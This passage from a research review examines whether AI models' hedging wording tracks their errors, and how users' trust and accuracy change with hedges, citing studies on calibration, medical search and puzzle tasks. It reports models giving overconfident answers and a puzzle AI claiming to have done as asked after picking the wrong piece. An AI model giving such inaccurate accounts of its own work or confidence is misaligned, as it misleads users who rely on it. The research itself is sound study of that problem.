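Users should draw a different conclusion from the same hedge when the model is more accurate. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its hedges have the same likelihood ratio, the chance of error is about 20% for a hedged answer and 9% for an unhedged one. A user who rejected every hedged answer would then be discarding four correct answers for every wrong one, so it would be more sensible to check those answers first.

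The AUC of the models' wording was only 0.56, which the hedging rates explain. In about 70% of pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both had a hedge or neither did, so a reader could not use hedges to choose between them. Only the wrong answer had a hedge in 22% of pairs, and only the right answer had one in 8%.

Half of the questions in this study were deliberately incomplete, which makes the models' hedges look less informative than they would be on ordinary questions. On the complete questions, the models hedged 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.7. On the incomplete ones, they hedged 27.3% and 16.4%, a ratio of 1.7. The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they answered anyway, they seldom said what they had assumed.

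The raters also defined hedges narrowly. They put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, so some of the answers they counted as unhedged did express mild doubt. They agreed only moderately on this category at first, but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again. Sadi and colleagues tested no proprietary models, and the five models they did test differed considerably. Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nemotron 3 Super left 83%.

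*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* does include proprietary models, though they are from 2025. The researchers trained a small program to convert hedges into confidence scores, using people's ratings of similar sentences. They asked models short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, first with no mention of uncertainty and then with an instruction to hedge when unsure. Separately, they asked for confidence as a number. The table shows the AUC of each method, with refusals counted as zero confidence.

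| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

When GPT-5 was not told to hedge, its wording did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones at all, although the confidence scores it gave on request did so fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges became quite informative when it was told to use them, but its confidence scores were uninformative. Users therefore can't count on one way of asking how sure a model is to work for every model.

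Readers can disagree about what a hedge means even when it is informative. For example, the same researchers consider both 30% and 70% confidence reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple."

### Whether uncertainty words follow internal confidence

Models may also use uncertainty words differently from people. If a model used "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident and "probably" whenever it was 60% confident, readers would misunderstand it at first, but they could learn what it meant by each word, or a program could translate the words. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models consistently use each word for a particular level of confidence.

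They examined 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets, and told each model to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence when unsure. To estimate the model's internal confidence in a sentence, they asked the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 2 out of 20 did, for example, the confidence would be 90%. For each uncertainty phrase, they then averaged the confidence of all the sentences containing it.

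The models' average confidence was similar across phrases. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of these averages was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The confidence behind each phrase also changed from one set of questions to another, so someone who learned how confident a model was when it used "perhaps" in one subject could misjudge it in the next.

Most of the models ranked their phrases in a similar order across subjects, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rank correlation between sets of questions (1 means an identical order, 0 no relation) was 0.86 when Liu and Cohan counted unhedged sentences as a separate category and 0.39 when they left them out. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. With such models, a reader can learn something from whether the model hedges,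 but little from whether it says "possibly" or "probably."

Research on stated percentages is only a little more encouraging. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that 30 models reported with measures of their internal confidence, and finds that the two are, on average, only weakly related from one question to the next. Models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, often reported higher confidence and were worse calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Users would therefore get the least warning on hard tasks, where errors are most common.

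*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older ones.

Part of the problem seems to be how models put internal information into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could estimate from a model's internal activity how likely its answer was to be right, even when its stated confidence was far off. They improved calibration by a factor of four to seven by adjusting that activity so that the stated confidence matched the estimate. The mismatch was much worse when the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response.

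That last finding fits a suggestion by Steyvers and colleagues that once a model has committed to an answer, it may produce text that supports it. They also suggest that training on human preferences favors the long, assured explanations people like. Either way, developers may be able to make hedges more informative without first making their models' answers more accurate.

### Whether readers notice a tentative tone

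In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) report that participants generally considered a medical chatbot confident whether its wording was confident or tentative. In their online survey, 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, read 15 short exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn or a child's high fever. After each exchange, they rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the chatbot sounded confident.

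An AI tool wrote the exchanges and varied their accuracy, their tone and whether they included a disclaimer. The researchers judged the accuracy themselves, without a clinician. Sorting their published averages by accuracy and tone shows what the confidence ratings followed:

| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.39 (5 exchanges) | 5.33 (5 exchanges) |
| Inaccurate advice | 4.01 (3 exchanges) | 4.10 (2 exchanges) |

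Tone made almost no difference to the confidence ratings, while accurate advice scored about 1.3 points higher than inaccurate advice. Participants may have been rating how much confidence the advice deserved, or bad advice may have made the chatbot seem less confident. Either way, the ratings are a poor measure of whether participants noticed the wording.

The wording did not test hedging fairly. One of the tentative replies, about a headache with visual disturbance, was "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration. Try resting and drinking more water." Only "probably" expresses doubt, while "just" and the direct instructions make the reply sound reassuring, so a reader could reasonably call it confident. Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge that they did not check whether the two tones differed.

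The study also never presented the same advice in two different wordings, and everyone read the exchanges in the same order. The main statistical tests compared how confident each reply sounded with how willing people were to follow it, so they don't show how changing the tone would affect that willingness. According to a summary of the participants' written comments, words such as "probably" and "maybe" lowered their confidence in the advice, but a language model wrote the summary and nobody checked it.

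The survey therefore doesn't contradict the strong effect that Steyvers and colleagues found for "I am not sure," but it raises the possibility that a single "probably" in otherwise firm advice is too weak to make people cautious. More precise wording has its own risk, since *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that users may trust an exact percentage too much.

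## Experiments that add hedges regardless of whether the answer is right

Chatbots hedge their wrong answers somewhat more often than their right ones. When users reject a hedged answer, they may be reacting to the hedge, or they may have noticed that the answer was weak. Researchers can separate these causes by adding hedges to right and wrong answers at the same rate. An ideal reader who knew this would ignore the hedges, since they don't indicate whether an answer is right, but real users don't know, so their response shows the effect of the wording alone.

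### A search engine that hedged at random

Kim and colleagues added hedges at random in their medical experiment. They ran it in September 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose eight yes-or-no questions that few people could answer from memory and that popular search engines did not answer directly. One was whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved spironolactone, a heart and blood-pressure drug, to treat acne. It has not, although doctors sometimes prescribe the drug for acne.

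The researchers took the fictional search engine's answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and edited them lightly. They picked four questions that Copilot had answered correctly and four that it had answered wrongly, including the one about spironolactone, so a participant who always followed the AI would do no better than one who guessed. Most answers gave some explanation, and all had links to sources. Participants could open the links, search the internet or ask someone, and the instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong even when it sounded convincing.

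Of the 404 participants, 114 never saw the AI's answers and 104 saw them without hedges. Another 92 saw first-person hedges on a random half of the answers, and 94 saw general hedges on a random half. The table gives the averages that Kim and colleagues estimated with statistical models. Participants gave the ratings on five-point scales.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
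|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answers that were right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Trust belief | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Trust intention | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

People who saw first-person hedges got more questions right than people who saw no hedges, but they agreed with the AI less often, had less confidence in its answers and were less willing to keep using it. All four differences were significant. General hedges changed accuracy, agreement and confidence in the same directions, but the changes were smaller and not significant. People were therefore least willing to keep using the version that helped them answer most accurately. Neither kind of hedge significantly changed trust belief, which includes how able and honest people thought the AI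 was.

People without the AI did best. They were significantly more accurate than people who saw its unhedged answers, and faster, taking 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13.

The researchers discarded 252 of the 656 responses they collected, for example because participants gave the same answer to every question or failed to recognize which questions they had just answered. That is a large share, but they had set the exclusion rules in advance.

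### Why uninformative hedges raised accuracy

This AI was right exactly half the time, so accuracy would have stayed the same if hedges had made people reject right and wrong answers equally often. To see what happened instead, Kim and colleagues looked separately at the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong. They had not planned this analysis and call it exploratory.

| Participants' accuracy when the AI was | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
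|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from questions the AI answered wrong. On these questions, first-person hedges reduced overreliance from 67.0% to 52.2%. People without the AI gave the wrong answer 35.3% of the time. The AI's unhedged mistakes therefore lowered people's accuracy by 31.7 points, and first-person hedges reduced that loss by 14.8 points, a little under half.

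A hedge that carries no information can still have this effect if it prompts people to check the answer elsewhere, since checking will usually confirm a right answer but may reveal a mistake in a wrong one. Participants' accounts fit this explanation. In the first-person group, they said they had done their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. They said they had based their final answer on the AI's for 57.4% of the hedged answers and 73.2% of the unhedged ones. Thirteen people wrote that the AI's uncertainty had led them to search for themselves, and eleven wrote that it had led them to use the links.

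However, the evidence for this explanation is incomplete. People in the first-person group did not click links more often when an answer had a hedge, and the three groups that saw the AI's answers did not differ significantly in the sources they used overall.

A hedge may also have made people read the answer itself more carefully. When asked whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella, the AI called it a "serious" one, which does not answer the question. One of the AI's two sources was a law firm's page about lawsuits. A suspicious reader could have noticed both problems without leaving the answer page.

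The hedged answers also lacked the "Yes" or "No" that began each unhedged answer, because the hedge replaced that word. For example, one question was whether the FDA approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before it approved it for chronic sinusitis. The unhedged reply began with "No" and then gave two dates, while the hedged replies gave only the dates, so readers had to work out the answer. This may have slowed people down and reduced agreement even without any expression of doubt, so it could account for some of the effect that the study attributes to hedging. Those who saw general hedges did spend longer on hedged answers than on unhedged ones (2.23 minutes compared with 1.84).

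### Whether the gain would carry over to a better AI

Random hedges are most useful when the AI is often wrong, because there are then more mistakes for users to catch and fewer right answers for them to reject. If *p* is the share of questions the AI answers correctly, the effect of a hedge on users' accuracy is:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × gain on wrong answers − *p* × loss on right answers

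The change is zero, and the hedge breaks even, when *p* equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within the same group gives one estimate of the gain and loss. In the first-person group, when the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 43.6% without a hedge and 52.0% with one, a gain of 8.4 points. When the AI was right, hedging lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.7 points. The break-even point is 8.4 ÷ (8.4 + 3.7), or about 70%. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues give the 92.9% as 92.2%, which would move the break-even point to about 74%.

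General hedges had larger effects in both directions within their group. Users' accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0% (15.2 points) when the AI was wrong and fell from 94.8% to 83.1% (11.7 points) when it was right. These effects would cancel out if the AI were right about 57% of the time.

| Share of questions the AI gets right | Effect of a first-person hedge | Effect of a general hedge |
|---|---|---|
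| 50% | +2.4 points | +1.8 points |
| 70% | −0.1 points | −3.6 points |
| 90% | −2.5 points | −9.0 points |

These numbers are only illustrative. They are based on exploratory estimates from eight questions and on the assumption that people would treat a hedge from a very accurate AI exactly as they treated one from an AI that was wrong half the time.

Comparing the groups with each other gives a more favorable result. On questions the AI got right, people who saw first-person hedges were right 90.2% of the time, compared with 88.7% for general hedges and 88.5% for no hedges. Neither kind of hedging reduced accuracy on these questions, so by this comparison hedging would not do harm at any level of AI accuracy. If the AI were right 90% of the time, first-person hedges would still raise people's overall accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points through their effect on the wrong answers alone.

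The two comparisons may disagree partly because people treat an AI's unhedged answers differently when it hedges others. When the AI was right and did not hedge, accuracy was 92.9% in the first-person group and 94.8% in the general group, compared with 88.5% among people who never saw a hedge. Part of the apparent loss in accuracy on hedged answers may therefore reflect a gain on unhedged ones. People in the first-person group also rejected 43.6% of the AI's unhedged wrong answers, compared with 33.0% in the group without hedges. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

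The comparison between groups is more relevant to a developer deciding whether an assistant should hedge at all, because it includes these effects on unhedged answers. The comparison within groups is better for deciding whether an assistant that already hedges some answers should hedge one more. Neither shows what would happen over months of use, when people might notice that the hedges were uninformative and start to ignore them.

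Compared with having no AI, seeing unhedged answers raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. An unhedged AI would therefore have to be right about 75% of the time for people to do better with it than with their own research. If the AI used first-person hedges on half of its answers, the threshold would be about 58%. The study's AI was right 50% of the time, which is below both thresholds.

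Hedges would involve less of a trade-off if they appeared only on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges placed this way and found that they reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 59% to 34% and did not significantly change acceptance of right ones.

### How users explained the hedges

About nine in ten of the people who saw hedges said they had noticed them. Kim and colleagues asked the two groups that saw hedges, 186 people in all, when and why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. The hedges were random, but most people (102) took them as a sign that the AI had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found no answer or conflicting ones. Ten thought the question was inherently difficult, five thought the hedges were meant to get users to check the answer, and three thought the developers had programmed the AI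 to hedge when its certainty was low.

A few were more cynical, suggesting that the AI hedged to seem human and thoughtful, to protect its credibility, to avoid blame for mistakes, or because its developers did not allow it to give medical advice without a caveat. People who think this way have less reason to doubt a hedged answer, because they would expect the AI to hedge even when it was right.

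People explained the AI's uncertainty somewhat differently depending on the wording. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed them to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% of those who saw general hedges. People who saw general hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5% compared with 41.3%). A general hedge such as "It's not clear" can express uncertainty without raising doubts about the AI's competence. Similarly, Gaertig and Simmons found that people disliked human advisers who said "I am not sure" but not advisers who expressed uncertainty about the event.

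Trust intention fits this interpretation, since it was significantly lower with first-person hedges than with general ones. No other measure differed significantly between the two wordings. First-person hedges significantly affected agreement and accuracy compared with no hedges, and general hedges did not, but the difference between the two wordings on those measures could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that "I'm not sure" makes people less willing to keep using an AI than "It's not clear" does, but weaker evidence that it is the better warning.

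Kim and colleagues suggest that first-person messages involve the reader more and so strengthen whatever the message conveys, whether a mild endorsement or a warning. They drew on marketing research by Oba and Berger (2022), who found that hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than impersonal ones such as "It feels like." If Kim and colleagues are right, a first-person claim of certainty could increase overreliance. Participants who saw first-person hedges did not rate the AI as more humanlike, so the effect of "I" does not seem to depend on people consciously thinking of the AI as a person.

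The trust questionnaire also offers some evidence on whether users see hedging as honest. Average trust belief, which combines questions about competence, honesty and good intentions, hardly changed. But ratings of the AI as competent and effective were lower with hedges (4.06 without hedges, 3.83 with first-person hedges and 3.98 with general ones), while ratings of it as truthful were higher (3.45, 3.60 and 3.85, in the same order). Ratings on the question that used the word "honest" rose only slightly (3.80, 3.85 and 3.90).

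Hedging may therefore make an AI seem slightly less capable and slightly more truthful, and the two effects cancel out in the average. The researchers did not test the individual questions for significance, and with so many questions, the gain in truthfulness could be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, it did not make people who saw first-person hedges more willing to use the AI.

### How people read a hedge without seeing the answer

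*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges without showing the answers. In the first experiment, 25 people in the United States imagined playing a trivia game with the help of an AI agent called Marvin. The questions were about capitals that most people find hard to name, such as Palau's. Participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's," and chose between relying on Marvin and looking the answer up later. Each person judged 106 questions. Most of the openings were phrases that language models had often produced in 2023, when the researchers told them to express their confidence.

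Participants relied on Marvin 10% of the time when the opening expressed uncertainty, 86% when it was a plain statement and 89% when it expressed certainty. They treated a plain statement almost as if Marvin had said it was sure, which is risky because models don't hedge most of their errors.

Responses varied widely between phrases that expressed some degree of confidence.

| Opening of the reply | Participants who relied on it |
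|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

"Probable" and "likely" mean nearly the same thing, but almost three times as many people relied on answers with "likely". "I think" split the participants almost evenly, so a developer who uses it can't predict whether a given user will take it as a warning. But only 25 people rated each phrase, so each person accounts for four percentage points. "I'm not confident, maybe it's" scored 20%, while two entries for the same phrase with "I am" scored 0% and 8%, so even fairly large gaps may be noise.

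This experiment showed no advantage for either first-person or general wording. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" scored 4% and "It is not clear, maybe it's" scored 8%, a difference of one person. Almost everyone rejected both, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

People relied on strongly hedged openings about one time in ten in this experiment, but they agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers in the medical experiment. Differences between the tasks explain much of this gap. Marvin's users saw no answer and could choose to look it up later without doing any work. The medical participants saw a detailed reply that took time to check, and they had to answer at once. Some of them would also have reached the same answer without the AI. The result from Zhou and colleagues shows how people interpret hedges when they have nothing else to go on, and it probably overstates how often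 hedges would stop people from relying on an answer in ordinary use.

Zhou and colleagues then ran three versions of the game in which participants saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each question whether they had made the right choice. Each version had 50 questions and 25 new participants. Participants earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. In the first version, Marvin's right answers were confident and its wrong answers were hedged. Participants made the right choice 97% of the time overall, and after about 20 questions they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

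In the other two versions, five of the first 20 answers were misleading, and Marvin's wording matched its accuracy from then on. When the five were confident but wrong, participants made the right choice 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% later. When the five were hedged but right, the figures were 66% and 98%. Needless hedges therefore led to more wrong choices at first, because participants rejected correct answers, but participants recovered completely once the hedges became informative. Those who had seen confident errors were still doing worse after 30 rounds of accurate wording.

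This agrees with the experiments on human advisers, in which a confident mistake damaged credibility more than excessive modesty did. It also suggests that a developer unsure how much an assistant should hedge would do less lasting harm by starting with too much hedging than too little. But the samples were small, and the researchers removed the worst-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who were not trying, which inflates the scores. Chatbot users also rarely learn whether an answer was right as quickly as these participants did.

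### Stronger and weaker hedges

Later experiments varied how much uncertainty the AI expressed. *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on a board match a clue. An AI gave each participant advice at one level of uncertainty (low, medium or high), using phrases such as "I'm sure that" or "It could be." Medium uncertainty gave the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, whether the AI's accuracy was high or low.

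The medium level may not have been a hedge, because Xu and colleagues describe it as "expressed in plain text," which could mean that the AI neither claimed to be sure nor expressed doubt. If so, their result would favor plain statements over both hedged and emphatic ones. If the text did express mild doubt, the result would suggest that a moderate hedge can improve performance without losing users' approval. Xu and colleagues recommend balanced expressions of uncertainty, but say that developers should put accuracy first, especially when the task is hard or the AI is weak.

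Codenames players did worse when the AI expressed high uncertainty than when it expressed medium uncertainty, whereas in the medical experiment "I'm not sure" raised accuracy. This may be because people can look up the answer to a medical question online, but the link between a clue and a word is a matter of judgment, so a player who distrusts the AI's suggestion can only guess. Participants in the multiple-choice experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also had to guess if they distrusted the AI.

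*人机互动中不确定性表达的双重效应* ("Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction," 2025), a Chinese experiment with 547 people, tested conversations with a language model about a controversial scientific issue. When the model expressed high uncertainty, people trusted the information and its source less, and saw more risk and less benefit in the issue. They also had longer conversations, with more turns. In some conversations the model played a journalist, a scientist or an ordinary internet user, but these roles made no significant difference to trust.

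The longer conversations suggest that doubt can make people curious enough to ask more questions. People may also have kept asking because they had not yet had a clear answer. A company that measured engagement by conversation length would count either case as a success, even though people's trust had fallen.

The experiments agree most closely that strong hedges lower trust or reliance. "I'm not sure" or a similarly plain statement reduced reliance in the medical and trivia experiments. High uncertainty reduced trust in the Chinese experiment, and in the Codenames experiment it produced lower trust and satisfaction than medium uncertainty. The experiments agree less about accuracy, which improved when people could look up the answer and the AI was often wrong. None of them shows that users generally respond better to an AI that expresses strong doubt, though milder or impersonal wording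 seems to lose less of their goodwill.

Uncertainty displays can also make people check less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked uncertainty in individual tokens, in relations within the answer, or in the answer as a whole. Marking uncertain tokens increased agreement with the AI, and according to the paper, such detailed cues can increase acceptance without helping people find errors. Marking uncertain relations did not increase agreement, but it led people to click fewer links and search the web less, and they reported relying more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty. They may have treated the display as a check that the AI had already done. If so, the display would have weakened the main benefit that a random hedge seems to offer, which is prompting people to look for the answer themselves.

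## Experiments that place hedges on the answers most likely to be wrong

If an assistant hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, users who reject every hedged answer give up few right ones, so hedging can lower overreliance without raising underreliance. If hedges are poorly matched to errors, users may reject right answers that are hedged, and wrong answers without a hedge may look safer because the assistant hedged others.

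Two rates measure how well an assistant's hedges match its errors. *Precision* is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong answers that are hedged. An assistant that hedges only once, on a wrong answer, has perfect precision but poor recall. If it hedges every answer, its recall is perfect, but its precision equals its overall error rate.

### A puzzle partner that hedged its mistakes

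*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* compares hedges placed using an answer key with hedges placed using the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. The experiment used recorded conversations from a puzzle game. A person sees a target pattern of four pieces and describes them to the AI model GPT-4.1, which picks from 24 similar pieces. If the person asks for the pink spiral and there are two, the AI may place the wrong one and report that it has done as asked.

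The participants, 210 adults in the United Kingdom, judged the AI's messages from the point of view of the person instructing it. They estimated how likely it was that the AI had picked the intended piece, then chose whether to proceed, have the AI undo the move, ask it to explain, or give a clearer instruction. Only proceeding counted as acceptance. The AI was right on about 36% of these turns, so a careful partner would often have chosen not to proceed. Each participant saw one of five versions, and 41 to 43 people saw each version.

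| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, hedges placed with the answer key | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, hedges placed by the model's estimate | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original messages, AI's board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

People who saw the original messages accepted right and wrong moves equally often. When the messages described the piece the AI had chosen, people could compare it with the instruction, and their acceptance of wrong moves fell by 21 points. Using the answer key to add hedges to the wrong moves lowered acceptance of them by another 21 points, though this second drop was only just statistically significant.

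The answer-key version hedged 36 turns, all of them wrong, and these made up about half of the AI's errors. The version based on the model's estimate hedged 42 turns, of which 29 were wrong (a precision of 69%) and 13 were right. The next table compares each version with the group that saw the same turns with descriptions but no hedges.

| Turns | Accepted without hedges | Accepted with hedges | Significant? |
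|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key: 36 wrong moves, hedged | 59% | 34% | Yes |
| Answer key: other wrong moves, not hedged | 51% | 37% | No test reported |
| Answer key: right moves, none hedged | 79% | 74% | No |
| Model's estimate: 29 wrong moves, hedged | 57% | 41% | No |
| Model's estimate: 13 right moves, hedged | 87% | 49% | No test reported |
| Model's estimate: other wrong moves, not hedged | 56% | 62% | No test reported |
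| Model's estimate: other right moves, not hedged | 69% | 72% | No test reported |

The drop from 59% to 34% is the firmest result, and it also held up in a test of whether the effect was consistent across the recorded conversations. The figure for right moves fell only from 79% to 74%, so hedging the wrong moves did little damage to the others. Hedges were placed using the answer key and never appeared on right moves, so this small change doesn't show how users would respond to a right answer that was hedged.

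The fall in acceptance from 87% to 49% suggests how hedging a right answer affects people's willingness to accept it, but it is based on only 13 turns. Without a hedge, people accepted 87% of those moves and only 69% of the other right moves, so acceptance had further to fall. Across all right moves, the model's hedges lowered acceptance by 18 points, which was not statistically significant.

The hedges' precision of 69% was only slightly better than chance. The AI was wrong on about 64% of these turns, so hedges placed at random would have had a precision of about 64%. The model's stated beliefs about which piece was meant did no better than chance at separating its right moves from its wrong ones on these turns (an AUC of 0.5). This version was therefore close to another experiment with random hedges, and it can't show how people would respond to an imperfect but useful signal.

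The paper concludes that hedges based on the model's own uncertainty can do more harm than good. The group that saw these hedges made worse decisions than the group that saw only descriptions, but the difference was not significant. There is stronger evidence that the two kinds of hedges differ in effect. People accepted right moves 37 points more often than wrong ones when the hedges were based on the answer key, but only 10 points more often when they were based on the model's estimate. The difference between these gaps was significant, even though the AI sounded equally unsure in both versions.

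Participants also rated how smooth the interaction was on a five-point scale. The average was 4.08 for the original messages, which had led to the worst decisions, and 3.29 for the answer-key hedges. The lowest average, 3.00, came from people who could see the AI's board and never saw a hedge. Noticing mistakes probably made the interaction seem less smooth, whether or not the AI expressed doubt. All participants judged recordings, and their choices had no effect on the game, so players in a live game might stop the AI less readily.

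### What precision and recall mean for 100 answers

In an invented example, an assistant gives 70 right and 30 wrong answers. Users accept 80% of its unhedged answers and 40% of its hedged ones, roughly in line with the puzzle experiment. Apart from the hedges, they have no way of telling which answers are right. Without hedges, users accept 56 right answers (80% of 70) and 24 wrong ones (80% of 30).

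Each hedge lowers the chance of acceptance by 40 points, so the expected results are:

right answers accepted = 56 − 0.4 × right answers hedged

wrong answers accepted = 24 − 0.4 × wrong answers hedged

The table applies these formulas to several ways of placing the hedges.

| Hedges | Wrong answers hedged (of 30) | Right answers hedged (of 70) | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
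|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 24 | 56 |
| On every error | 30 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 12 | 56 |
| On half of the errors | 15 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 18 | 56 |
| On a random half of all answers | 15 | 35 | 30% | 50% | 18 | 42 |
| At models' ordinary rates | 7 | 8 | 47% | 23% | 21 | 53 |
| When the model's estimated uncertainty is high | 20 | 29 | 41% | 67% | 16 | 44 |

The hedges in the third and fourth rows have the same recall and prevent the same six mistakes, but the random hedges also stop users from accepting 14 right answers. The fifth row uses the hedging rates that Sadi and colleagues measured, about 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones. Those hedges change little because there are so few of them, and they stop users from accepting about as many right answers as wrong ones.

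The last row uses results for GPT-5.5, the newest model in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*. The researchers calculated that if the model hedged every puzzle move on which its estimated uncertainty was at or above the median, it would hedge 68% of its wrong moves but also 41% of its right ones. In the example, users would then accept eight fewer wrong answers and 12 fewer right ones.

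Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Hedging pays if its precision exceeds this threshold:

break-even precision = cost of rejecting a right answer ÷ (cost of rejecting a right answer + cost of accepting a wrong one)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and neither of the last two rows reaches it. If accepting a wrong drug dose is nine times as bad as spending a few minutes checking a right one, the threshold is 10%, and even randomly placed hedges meet it. The example also assumes that users treat a hedge the same way whether or not the answer is right. Users who check hedged answers, as some participants did in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, would keep more of the right ones.

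### Highlighting the doubtful part of an answer

A warning can also mark the particular fact that may be wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people which of two sport utility vehicles had more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, 90 participants used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. People with the AI tool were faster and more satisfied, but they relied too much on it when it was wrong. For example, the tool tended to give the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down.

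In a second experiment, the AI tool showed some users color-coded highlights, based on confidence, on information likely to be wrong. These users spotted incorrect information substantially more often and made more accurate decisions, while most other measures hardly changed. Highlighting a figure shows users what to check, so they don't have to find the doubtful part themselves, as they would if the hedge covered the whole answer.

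*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested real uncertainty estimates from GPT-4o mini, with less encouraging results. Its 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions, four of which the AI got right. None of the uncertainty displays reliably improved participants' accuracy. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but did not change how often they agreed with the AI. The researchers wanted the displays to be as fallible as current methods, so they did not select answers for which the estimates were informative. They suggest that the questions may have been too hard for any display to help.

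Highlighting may affect users' confidence differently from their choices. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people shown a disclaimer about relying on the model gained less confidence when they wrongly followed its advice than when they rightly followed it. No other intervention, including highlighting uncertain text, had this effect.

### How a few confident mistakes affect later trust

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) used a betting game of 60 questions to study what users learn about an assistant over time, which single judgments don't show. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each question, participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgment. They then learned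 the result.

The AI was normally right 70% of the time, with 45% to 85% confidence when right and 20% to 55% when wrong. One group saw only answers that followed this pattern. In the other groups, the answers to questions 11 to 15 were either wrong with 70% to 100% confidence or right with 10% to 40% confidence. The normal pattern then returned for the last 45 questions.

After five confident mistakes, people bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw no such mistakes. They also judged the AI's answers correctly less often (78% compared with 89%). Five correct answers given with low confidence reduced bets much less, though still significantly, but they reduced earnings almost as much. People went on to earn 4.2 cents per question after the underconfident answers, 4.0 after the confident mistakes and 5.2 if they had seen neither. Underconfidence may therefore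 reduce trust in an AI less than false confidence does and still leave users worse off.

A further experiment varied the number of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Later earnings per question | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% |
| 1 | 4.8 cents | 6.4 cents | 88% |
| 3 | 5.0 cents | 5.9 cents | 82% |
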